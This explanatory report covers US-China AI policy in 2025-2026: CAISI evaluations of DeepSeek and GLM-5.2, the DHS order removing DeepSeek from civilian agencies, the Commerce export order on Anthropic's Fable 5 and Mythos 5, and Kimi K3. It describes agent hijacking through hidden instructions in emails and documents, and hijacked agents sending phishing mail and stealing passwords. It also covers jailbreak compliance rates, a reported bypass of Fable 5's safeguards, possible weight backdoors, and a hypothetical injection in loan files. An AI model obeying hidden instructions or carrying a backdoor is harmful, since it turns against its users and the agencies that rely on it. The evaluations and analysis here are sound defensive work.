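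The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. Despite DeepSeek's reputation for low cost, an American model that Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini achieved similar results for 35% less on average.

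The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. Agents built on the updated R1, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, the updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

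CAISI also asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This result is the most open to dispute, because someone has to decide which statements count as misleading. The government also had an interest in the outcome. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, used the release to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", and the president's AI plan had required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

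Some of CAISI's later results favour Chinese developers, which makes it harder to dismiss the centre as a mouthpiece. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields and found it more cost-efficient than American models of similar ability. It compared the model with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model close enough in both performance and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare costs, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

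On ability, V4 was the best Chinese model that CAISI had tested, but its scores varied a great deal:

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
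| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% (estimated) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

CAISI combined these results using a method that psychologists developed to compare students who sit different exams. The method gives each model *i* an ability θ<sub>i</sub> and each task *j* a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>). The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability matches difficulty and approaches 1 as ability rises further above difficulty. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores, then converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

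V4 scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier and roughly level with GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own benchmark results, V4 had matched models that were only about two months old.

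CAISI's figure is more credible than DeepSeek's because DeepSeek had chosen its benchmarks, while CAISI committed to its own before seeing the results and included two that developers could not have trained on. CAISI's eight-month figure still depends on how it weighted the five fields. V4 did badly on ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, which counted as much as three mathematics benchmarks together because CAISI gave every field equal weight. An agency that wanted help with mathematics or science questions would have noticed a much smaller gap.

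The V4 evaluation covered ability and cost, while CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on a model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), has more on security. CAISI ran each model as an agent in a simulated office and planted attacks in its emails, calendar and documents. None of the 31 publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, which appeared more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models in the comparison. When CAISI's automated system searched for new attacks, however, GLM-5.2 resisted for less time than the closed American models. Not every Chinese model shares DeepSeek's poor result from 2025, and a rule based on nationality would miss the difference.

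### Data, behaviour and hidden flaws

American officials have given three kinds of reasons for banning DeepSeek, and often list them together. The reasons differ in what causes the harm and what would prevent it.

DeepSeek's app sends what a federal employee types to servers in China, where the authorities can compel the company to hand it over. This risk depends on who runs the server, so even flawless models would not remove it, but an agency can avoid it by running downloaded weights on American machines.

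Unsafe or biased behaviour comes from a model's weights. CAISI measured it on downloaded copies, so hosting a model in the United States instead of China would not improve its scores. Further training may reduce the behaviour, or it may weaken the developer's safeguards. A company can also limit the damage with controls outside the model, such as requiring a person's approval before an agent sends email. An attacker who hijacks such an agent may have no link to the Chinese government.

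Hidden flaws are defects that ordinary testing may not reveal. Some are conventional software bugs, such as the critical vulnerabilities that the security company NowSecure found in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which affect only people who install it. A downloaded file could also contain malicious code, but engineers can scan for it or use file formats that store only numbers. The hardest flaw to rule out is a backdoor, a behaviour that a developer trains into the model's weights and that appears only after a particular phrase or date. Nobody can yet inspect billions of weights and certify that they contain no backdoor. Americans cannot rule one out in DeepSeek's models, just as they cannot in any other model whose training they did not observe.

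The evidence is strongest for the data risk, which follows from DeepSeek's privacy policy and Chinese law. CAISI's measurements support the concern about behaviour, at least for the 2025 models. American officials have raised the possibility of a backdoor in DeepSeek's weights but have offered no evidence of one.

### The order to civilian agencies

On 24 July 2026 Secretary Markwayne Mullin of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, requiring civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they had. The public learned of the order only on 19 October, a day before a notice of it appeared in the Federal Register. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the notice and the signed order in its appendix.

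The DeepSeek order rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the law on supply-chain exclusion orders. Once the Federal Acquisition Security Council recommends an order, DHS decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for military ones, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). The DeepSeek order therefore covers only civilian agencies, and it exempts their national security systems and their systems for the most sensitive intelligence.

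The order requires agencies to exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement, including from lists of approved products and online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove those products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Both requirements took effect immediately, with no wind-down period. Until removal is complete, the order encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic, add controls against data theft and flag unusual activity.

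An agency that needs more time, or wants to keep a product, can request an exception from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS. It must give a "compelling justification", such as the effect on a critical mission, and can propose other ways to reduce the risk. The deadline is 60 days after the order was issued. If the count starts on 24 July, the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the public knew of the order. If it starts at publication, the deadline would be 19 December. Bot Mutiny notes that the notice does not settle which date applies.

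DHS cited all three kinds of risk. It noted that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the state wide access to private companies' systems, and that prompts from federal employees or vendors could yield "actionable intelligence". It also mentioned the flaws in the iPhone app and warned that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, the House committee's report and NowSecure's analysis of the app, among other sources. Much of this evidence concerns the app and the service, but the ban on third-party products also covers software that uses neither.

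The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" could be read broadly. It plainly covers a product that runs on DeepSeek's weights. It might also cover an American model trained on R1's outputs, which contains none of DeepSeek's weights. DeepSeek itself released versions of Meta's Llama trained this way. Read literally, the phrase could even cover an ordinary program whose author used DeepSeek to write some of the code. An agency would struggle to detect such uses, and *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls tracking third-party products a major challenge.

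Like other orders under this law, the order does not restrict private use, and it binds companies only in their role as federal contractors or subcontractors, according to the rules in the eCFR. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that a separate contract clause bars those companies from supplying a banned product or using one to perform the contract, and requires them to check the government's contracting website for new orders. The government has had to include the clause in new contracts since December 2023, according to the National Law Review.

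### An American copy in Virginia

Suppose a contractor sells the Department of Agriculture a program that summarises farm loan applications for staff. The program runs on a copy of DeepSeek V4 that an American firm downloaded, fine-tuned on old loan files and now hosts in a data centre in Virginia.

The data risk that worried DHS is gone, because farmers' names and finances go from the department to an American host in Virginia. Nobody opens an account with DeepSeek, and the company receives none of the data. The department still has to trust the host with the data, as it would any cloud supplier, but it could monitor outgoing traffic for unexpected connections to China.

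The behavioural risk remains, because an applicant could hide an instruction in an uploaded document that tells the model to describe the loan as safe, or to include another farmer's details in the summary. CAISI's 2025 results are a reason to worry about this, though it tested DeepSeek's original models and not this firm's copy. Fine-tuning on loan files teaches the model the vocabulary of farm credit but probably does little to make it resist hidden instructions. The department would have to test the finished product. Party narratives about Chinese history would hardly matter for this use.

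Some risk of hidden flaws also remains. The bugs in the iPhone app don't matter here because nobody uses the app. The American firm can scan the files for malware, but neither it nor the department can prove that the weights contain no backdoor. They can limit what a backdoor could do, for example by cutting the model off from the internet and having staff read the original application before approving a loan.

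The order makes no allowance for these precautions. The program is a third-party product developed with DeepSeek's model, so the department must remove it immediately, wherever the server is located, unless it obtains an exception. The precautions could help only as the "alternative mitigations" in the department's request for that exception. If its contract contains the clause, the contractor may no longer supply the program or use it in the department's work. It must also report the product within three business days of identifying it. The American firm, as a subcontractor, faces the same restrictions. Both companies may still sell the program to a private bank.

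The contractor could also switch from DeepSeek's weights to another Chinese model, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Zhipu's GLM-5.2, without violating the order, which names only DeepSeek and its affiliates. The department would be just as uncertain about backdoors, though GLM-5.2 might be harder to hijack. Banning one supplier makes sense if the main concern is its servers, but it is a poor way to control what is inside downloaded weights.

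### Beijing's replies on 20 October

China's foreign ministry and MOFCOM both objected on the day the notice appeared in the Federal Register. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of overstretching national security and politicising technology and trade, and promised that China would protect its companies' rights. Zhang (2026) reported in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, an article for the state-run Global Times, that a MOFCOM spokesperson went further and accused Washington of ignoring the consensus between the two presidents and using security as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

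MOFCOM also promised "all necessary measures" in response to any action that caused "substantive harm" to China's interests. The condition allowed the ministry to do nothing, because it did not have to decide whether losing some federal customers was substantive harm. The ministry had also promised "all necessary measures" in July in response to American plans to investigate and possibly sanction Chinese AI companies.

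Neither spokesperson announced a countermeasure that day. China's draft export controls on AI came out on 16 October, three days before the American order became public, so they could not have been a response to its publication.

Chinese commentators in the same article argued that the ban would mainly hurt American agencies. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, expected it to raise their AI costs "substantially". CAISI's figures suggest a smaller effect, at least where GPT-5.4 mini can do the work, since V4 was at most 53% cheaper than that model and cost more on two benchmarks. Ma was more convincing in pointing out that Washington can block open models inside its own agencies but cannot contain their wider use. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese models had already handled more than 30% of American companies' use every week since early February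 2026, according to CNBC figures that Zhang cites.

MOFCOM's spokesperson called the order one of several "discriminatory restrictive measures", a term also used in China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The wording could matter to contractors with offices in China, because DeepSeek could try to sue them under that law for dropping its model. However, the spokesperson did not invoke the law in the remarks that the Global Times reported, and Chinese officials use such language freely.

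## The American export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Six weeks before DHS signed its order against DeepSeek, the Commerce Department restricted two American models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that restrict its answers on sensitive cybersecurity, biology and chemistry topics (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

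The models succeeded Mythos Preview, which had alarmed governments in April. According to Anthropic, the model had uncovered serious security flaws by the thousand, including some in browsers and operating systems. Such findings can help attackers break in as well as help defenders fix flaws, so Anthropic gave the preview only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, eventually took part, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026).

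The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers and kept its older models running.

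In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models (Kim, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, 2026). An anonymous source told Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos 5 (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*, 2026), but the government has not confirmed this. That suspicion would explain why the government acted quickly, but not why the order also applied to Canadians and to Anthropic's own engineers.

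Anthropic understood that the immediate cause was a report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find too. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models on those grounds, developers could release almost nothing new.

Anthropic also objected to the procedure, because the letter gave no details of the security concern. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay on AI policy one day before the order. The essay endorsed binding tests before release and government power to block any model that failed them, according to *Will the New Export Controls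 Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026).

Anthropic later tested other models on the same report. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order kept foreigners from a capability that a Chinese company already offered. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the tests covered only the behaviour in one report, while officials may have worried about what the next bypass would reveal.

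### How the controls ended

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He left the requirement for Fable 5 in place, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For four days, some American organisations could use Mythos 5, but nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5, which has more safeguards.

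Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

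Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless programming requests more often. It promised government testers staff, computing power, and early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary version of such cooperation, in which developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. It looked less voluntary after the Anthropic case. OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers do not follow the executive order, S&P Global (2026) reported.

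Kessler also told the committee that BIS had not put the order through an interagency review, because such letters do not require one. Additions to the Entity List do require that review, and BIS had not added anyone since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. That summer Commerce acted against an American developer while DeepSeek's listing was still on hold.

### Can a chatbot's answer be an export?

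Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It often sends such letters to American chip companies about particular Chinese buyers. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, considered the instrument familiar. But he called its breadth unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), because Commerce had closed two previously unrestricted models to every foreign national.

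Egan also asked why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. In February the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk, and some observers suspected that the administration was targeting it. Egan thought Commerce could settle the matter by publishing the nature of the threat and what a developer must do about it. He warned that without broader safety rules, Commerce might have to rely solely on one-off private letters, and neither industry nor the public would know what danger the letters addressed.

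Egan wrote before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. In the letter, Lutnick cited two powers. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the concern about military intelligence has a factual basis, but knows of no earlier case in which Commerce used these grounds to require a licence for all foreigners everywhere.

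A more basic problem is whether using a model counts as receiving an export at all. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use of Fable is probably not such a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as release. In three earlier opinions, it advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

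Commerce could answer that access amounts to transfer, because a rival could distil Fable from enough of its replies. The essay counters that the rules on releases to foreigners exempt compiled software, even though engineers can work backwards from it to something like the source code. This is a good argument against the order as written, which treated a person who asked one question the same as a laboratory that sent millions. It would be weaker against an order aimed only at bulk users.

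Alan Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, was less sceptical and found "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for the order. He has also suggested that a model's individual replies could count as controlled technology if someone needs them to develop a controlled item, although Lutnick's letter named the models, not their replies. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted it a week later, so the court may never decide whether it was lawful.

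### The AI Diffusion Framework's control on weights

The Biden administration had tried to control models differently, through the AI Diffusion Framework, which it issued in January 2025 during its last week in office. The rule mainly limited how many advanced chips each country could buy, but it also created the first American export control on model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for close allies and for models whose weights the developer had published. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about two months to reach the licensing threshold.

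Under that rule, an American developer would have needed a licence to copy its model's weights to a data centre in many foreign countries. A foreign bank that sent prompts to the same model on an American server would not have needed one, because it would have received no weights. The June 2026 order did apply to foreign customers like that bank.

A threshold also lets a developer work out in advance whether its model is covered. Lutnick's letter named two products, and other laboratories could only guess whether their next model would prompt a similar letter. But training compute is an indirect measure of danger, because a model trained for hacking might fall below the 10^26 threshold and a harmless model might be well above it.

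On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the framework's requirements were due to take effect, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies. Thirteen months later it imposed a stricter control on two models, which Egan called "a remarkable contrast". Dropping the framework had also left Commerce without a ready-made category for model weights, so it had to rely on broader powers to act quickly.

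### Chinese reactions to Mythos

The order had little effect on Chinese users because Anthropic did not offer its models in China. Chinese companies and officials worried more about what Mythos could do and who had access to it.

At a conference in Beijing on 24 June, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360 and a member of China's top political advisory body, said that because Project Glasswing had excluded China, American organisations could use Mythos to look for flaws in Chinese systems while Chinese defenders could not even see it. He called this "one-way transparency", according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon and said a Chinese equivalent would provide "reciprocal strategic deterrence".

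He then presented two products. Tulongfeng, which he called "China's version of Mythos", searches for vulnerabilities, and Yitianzhen automates defence. 360 said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105. Zhou admitted that Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in basic ability, but said 360 had made up for this by combining them with security experts, databases of known flaws and automated tools. Zhou had a commercial interest in raising the alarm, but state media were also writing of Mythos's "unprecedented cyberattack capabilities".

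Other Chinese security firms and leading state universities were also building AI agents and training specialists, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). Citing the Wall Street Journal, TechNews' *全球 AI 競爭格局重新洗牌？* (2026) reported that Chinese systems had caught up with Mythos on some security tasks, and pointed to Zhipu's new model. These efforts responded to the abilities Anthropic had demonstrated in April. The June order came too late to have prompted much of the work, though it was good publicity for the companies.

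Zhipu immediately took advantage of the order. When it released GLM-5.2, the company wrote on social media that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Its shares rose more than 30% in Hong Kong on Monday 15 June.

Chinese officials were more guarded in public. In private they feared that Mythos could become an offensive cyber weapon, according to *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026), published in August, shortly before a planned meeting between Xi and Trump. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported. He warned of serious risks to China's critical infrastructure but did not claim that anyone had used either model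 against China. He also criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems".

Chen did not discuss China's own cyber operations, which Beijing routinely denies. A few days earlier, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of its members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Some Chinese users evidently got access despite Anthropic's refusal to serve China, which gives some support to American fears about access.

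### Did the order give Beijing a precedent?

On 7 July, a week after Lutnick lifted the controls, *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access to their models. The article's headline described Beijing as mirroring the American crackdown. The timing is consistent with that description, and Washington had just shown that a government could treat a commercial model as a controlled export.

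Chinese officials did not need an American example. They had added recommendation algorithms to the technology export catalogue in 2020, and they had ordered Meta to give up Manus more than six weeks before the Anthropic order. The most novel part of the American order was the US Commerce Department's restriction on remote access to Anthropic's models. China's October draft would leave remote access unrestricted and control the transfer of the technology itself, so Chinese officials were probably not copying Washington.

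The order may still have strengthened Beijing's argument, because American officials would now find it harder to object in principle when another government requires licences for its best models. However, Chen's September article criticised foreign export controls without citing them to justify Chinese ones. The order could also serve as a warning to Chinese officials, because the harm to Anthropic's customers was visible within hours and the American government withdrew the order after 18 days.

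### Did foreign customers turn to Chinese models?

Many analysts expected the order to help Chinese developers, because no government can switch off weights that a customer has already downloaded. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), called this "a big advantage to open models" and added that export controls always encourage alternative suppliers.

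OpenRouter's traffic allows a rough test. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an independent blog post, gives each developer's share of the text that users sent to models through the service in June. Fable 5 was available for only the first three days of the second week.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
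| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Zhipu | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

Zhipu's gain probably came largely from its Chinese rivals, because the combined share of the five Chinese developers fell slightly over the month. The blog concludes instead that Zhipu took most of the share Anthropic lost. Anthropic's loss is also smaller if measured from the week before Fable's release, at 1.5 percentage points instead of 3.1. The blog's figure of zero for Zhipu's share in the first week is doubtful, since its daily figures imply nearly 2%. Correcting it would make the fall in the combined Chinese share larger.

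Zhipu released GLM-5.2 within days of the order, so the effects of the release and the order are hard to separate. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the release one of several responses to the order. Zhipu's marketing may have been a response, but the company must have begun training the model well before 12 June.

The larger shift towards Chinese models began before the order. They already handled 61% of OpenRouter's traffic in February, according to Gülen's *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (2026). Their share of American companies' use rose from under 10% in mid-2025 to about 60% in July 2026, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

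Price is a better explanation for most of this. A million tokens (word fragments) of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Coinbase and Shopify adopted Chinese models to cut costs, and that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek for the same reason. By August, well after Fable's return, Anthropic had only about 12% of OpenRouter's traffic but roughly half of all spending there (Fortune, 2026). Customers were sending most of their work to cheaper models and paying Anthropic for the rest. Lingering distrust could have contributed to the later decline, but these figures cannot show whether it did.

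OpenRouter's figures are also a poor guide to what foreign governments and large companies wanted, because they leave out contracts made directly with developers and models that customers download and run themselves, the obvious choice for anyone afraid of losing access. Statements from the time are a better guide, and they suggest that most of these customers did not want to depend on China either. On 16 June Sung Kim, the founder of the South Korean AI company Upstage, urged his country to become as self-reliant in AI as possible. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for its cyber defences, while the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its own model as free of export-control risk. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over Anthropic a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to secure its own AI.

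Two days after the order, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, though it must have begun the work earlier. Governments that want their own AI often start from open-weight models, and many of the best are Chinese, so even a search for independence can increase the use of Chinese models. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported on 26 June that experts saw two main obstacles to Washington's effort to sell American AI abroad: its habit of deciding on access "on the fly" and its neglect of China's campaign to spread open models.

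## Kimi K3 and American proposals to limit private use of Chinese models

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. American officials were already worried about private companies running Chinese models. K3 made this concern more urgent because it performed almost as well as the best American models and Moonshot planned to give away the weights, which it did on 27 July.

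K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the first open-weight model of that size, according to Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). Most of its layers consist of 896 small networks called experts, and the model selects 16 of them for each token, so only about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. This reduces computation, but the full weights still take up 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running them on at least 64 linked processors. Few companies own such a machine, so most American users need either a cloud company to host K3 or Moonshot's own API.

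The licence gives Moonshot some control over those hosts. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, notes that the company's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to the model and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low", since nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. While Airbnb can use an older Chinese model on an American server without dealing with its developer, an American cloud company above the threshold needs Moonshot's agreement to sell access to K3.

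Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. The output price is less than a third of Fable 5's $50 but more than four times what DeepSeek charges for V4 Pro. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts K3's pricing with R1's and concludes that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute. American companies that chose K3 were paying partly for quality.

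The scores below come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 were leading American models that month.

| Benchmark | Task | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics problems | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
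| SWE-Marathon | Very long programming tasks | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional office work (Elo rating) | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 | 1593 |

Moonshot conceded that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and that users would notice the difference. The gap was small on many tasks. Under the usual Elo formula, Fable 5's 61-point lead in office work means a judge would prefer its output to K3's about 59% of the time. K3 also beat Opus 4.8, which had been at the frontier only weeks before, on 43 of the 45 benchmarks in the model card.

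Moonshot chose these benchmarks and ran many of the tests itself, often with its own coding software. Some comparisons are also unfair to Fable 5. On SWE-Marathon, where K3 did best, 35% of Fable 5's tasks triggered a "fallback", which Moonshot acknowledges may have lowered Fable 5's score. DeepSeek's own results had made V4 look about six months closer to the frontier than CAISI's tests did, so K3's scores deserve similar caution. But outside evidence also placed K3 near the top. In blind tests by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred K3's front-end code (the code for the part of a website or app that users see) to that of every leading American model, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

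### The debate before and after the release

The US government was interested in private use of Chinese models before K3 came out. In April 2026 two House committees wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, about the Chinese models in their products. On 8 July, eight days before K3's release, CNBC reported that the government wanted to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI, according to a summary in Engadget (Cooper, 2026). A passage from the CNBC story posted on Slashdot mentions federal procurement bans that would also apply to private companies serving the government.

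Axios reported on 20 July that K3 had revived efforts to impose a de facto ban. Its anonymous sources did not expect an outright ban. One described "slower and more durable" pressure through procurement rules, threats to use the Entity List, and public campaigns against American companies that used Chinese models. Another described a plan to publicise possible backdoors and encourage American open-source developers. A third said that leading AI laboratories or their allies came to the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models.

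David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, voiced that last suspicion when he wrote that the leading closed laboratories, "already a duopoly" by revenue, wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. He had also treated K3 as a reason not to regulate American companies. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports his complaint that the country was hindering itself with bans on data centres and proposals for federal approval of new models. K3's release therefore strengthened two opposing camps, the officials who wanted to keep Chinese models out and the advisers who wanted American developers to move faster.

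By 24 July the White House had taken a position between them. It defended open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). This allowed officials to act against a Chinese company over its conduct without opposing open-weight models, which many American businesses relied on. On the same day the Department of Homeland Security signed its order against DeepSeek, but it did not make the order public until October.

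The White House's voluntary framework for testing new models then left out open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it was never going to be "the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". A voluntary framework gives the government no influence over a developer in Beijing that declines to take part. Any limit on private use would have to work through the American companies that host these models, use them, or sell products built on them.

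### Why DeepSeek stayed off the Entity List

Adding Chinese companies to the Entity List was the best-known option and the one that had advanced furthest inside the government. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, from 16 June 2026, reports that in 2025 an interagency committee approved DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the list, but that the Commerce Department had published no new listings since October.

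The allegations against DeepSeek concerned its conduct rather than the quality of its model. A State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that the company supported China's military and intelligence operations and tried to get restricted American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Others on the unpublished list had allegedly supplied parts for Russian drones found in Poland or sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. At least 75 worked in advanced semiconductors, the equipment to make them, or AI models.

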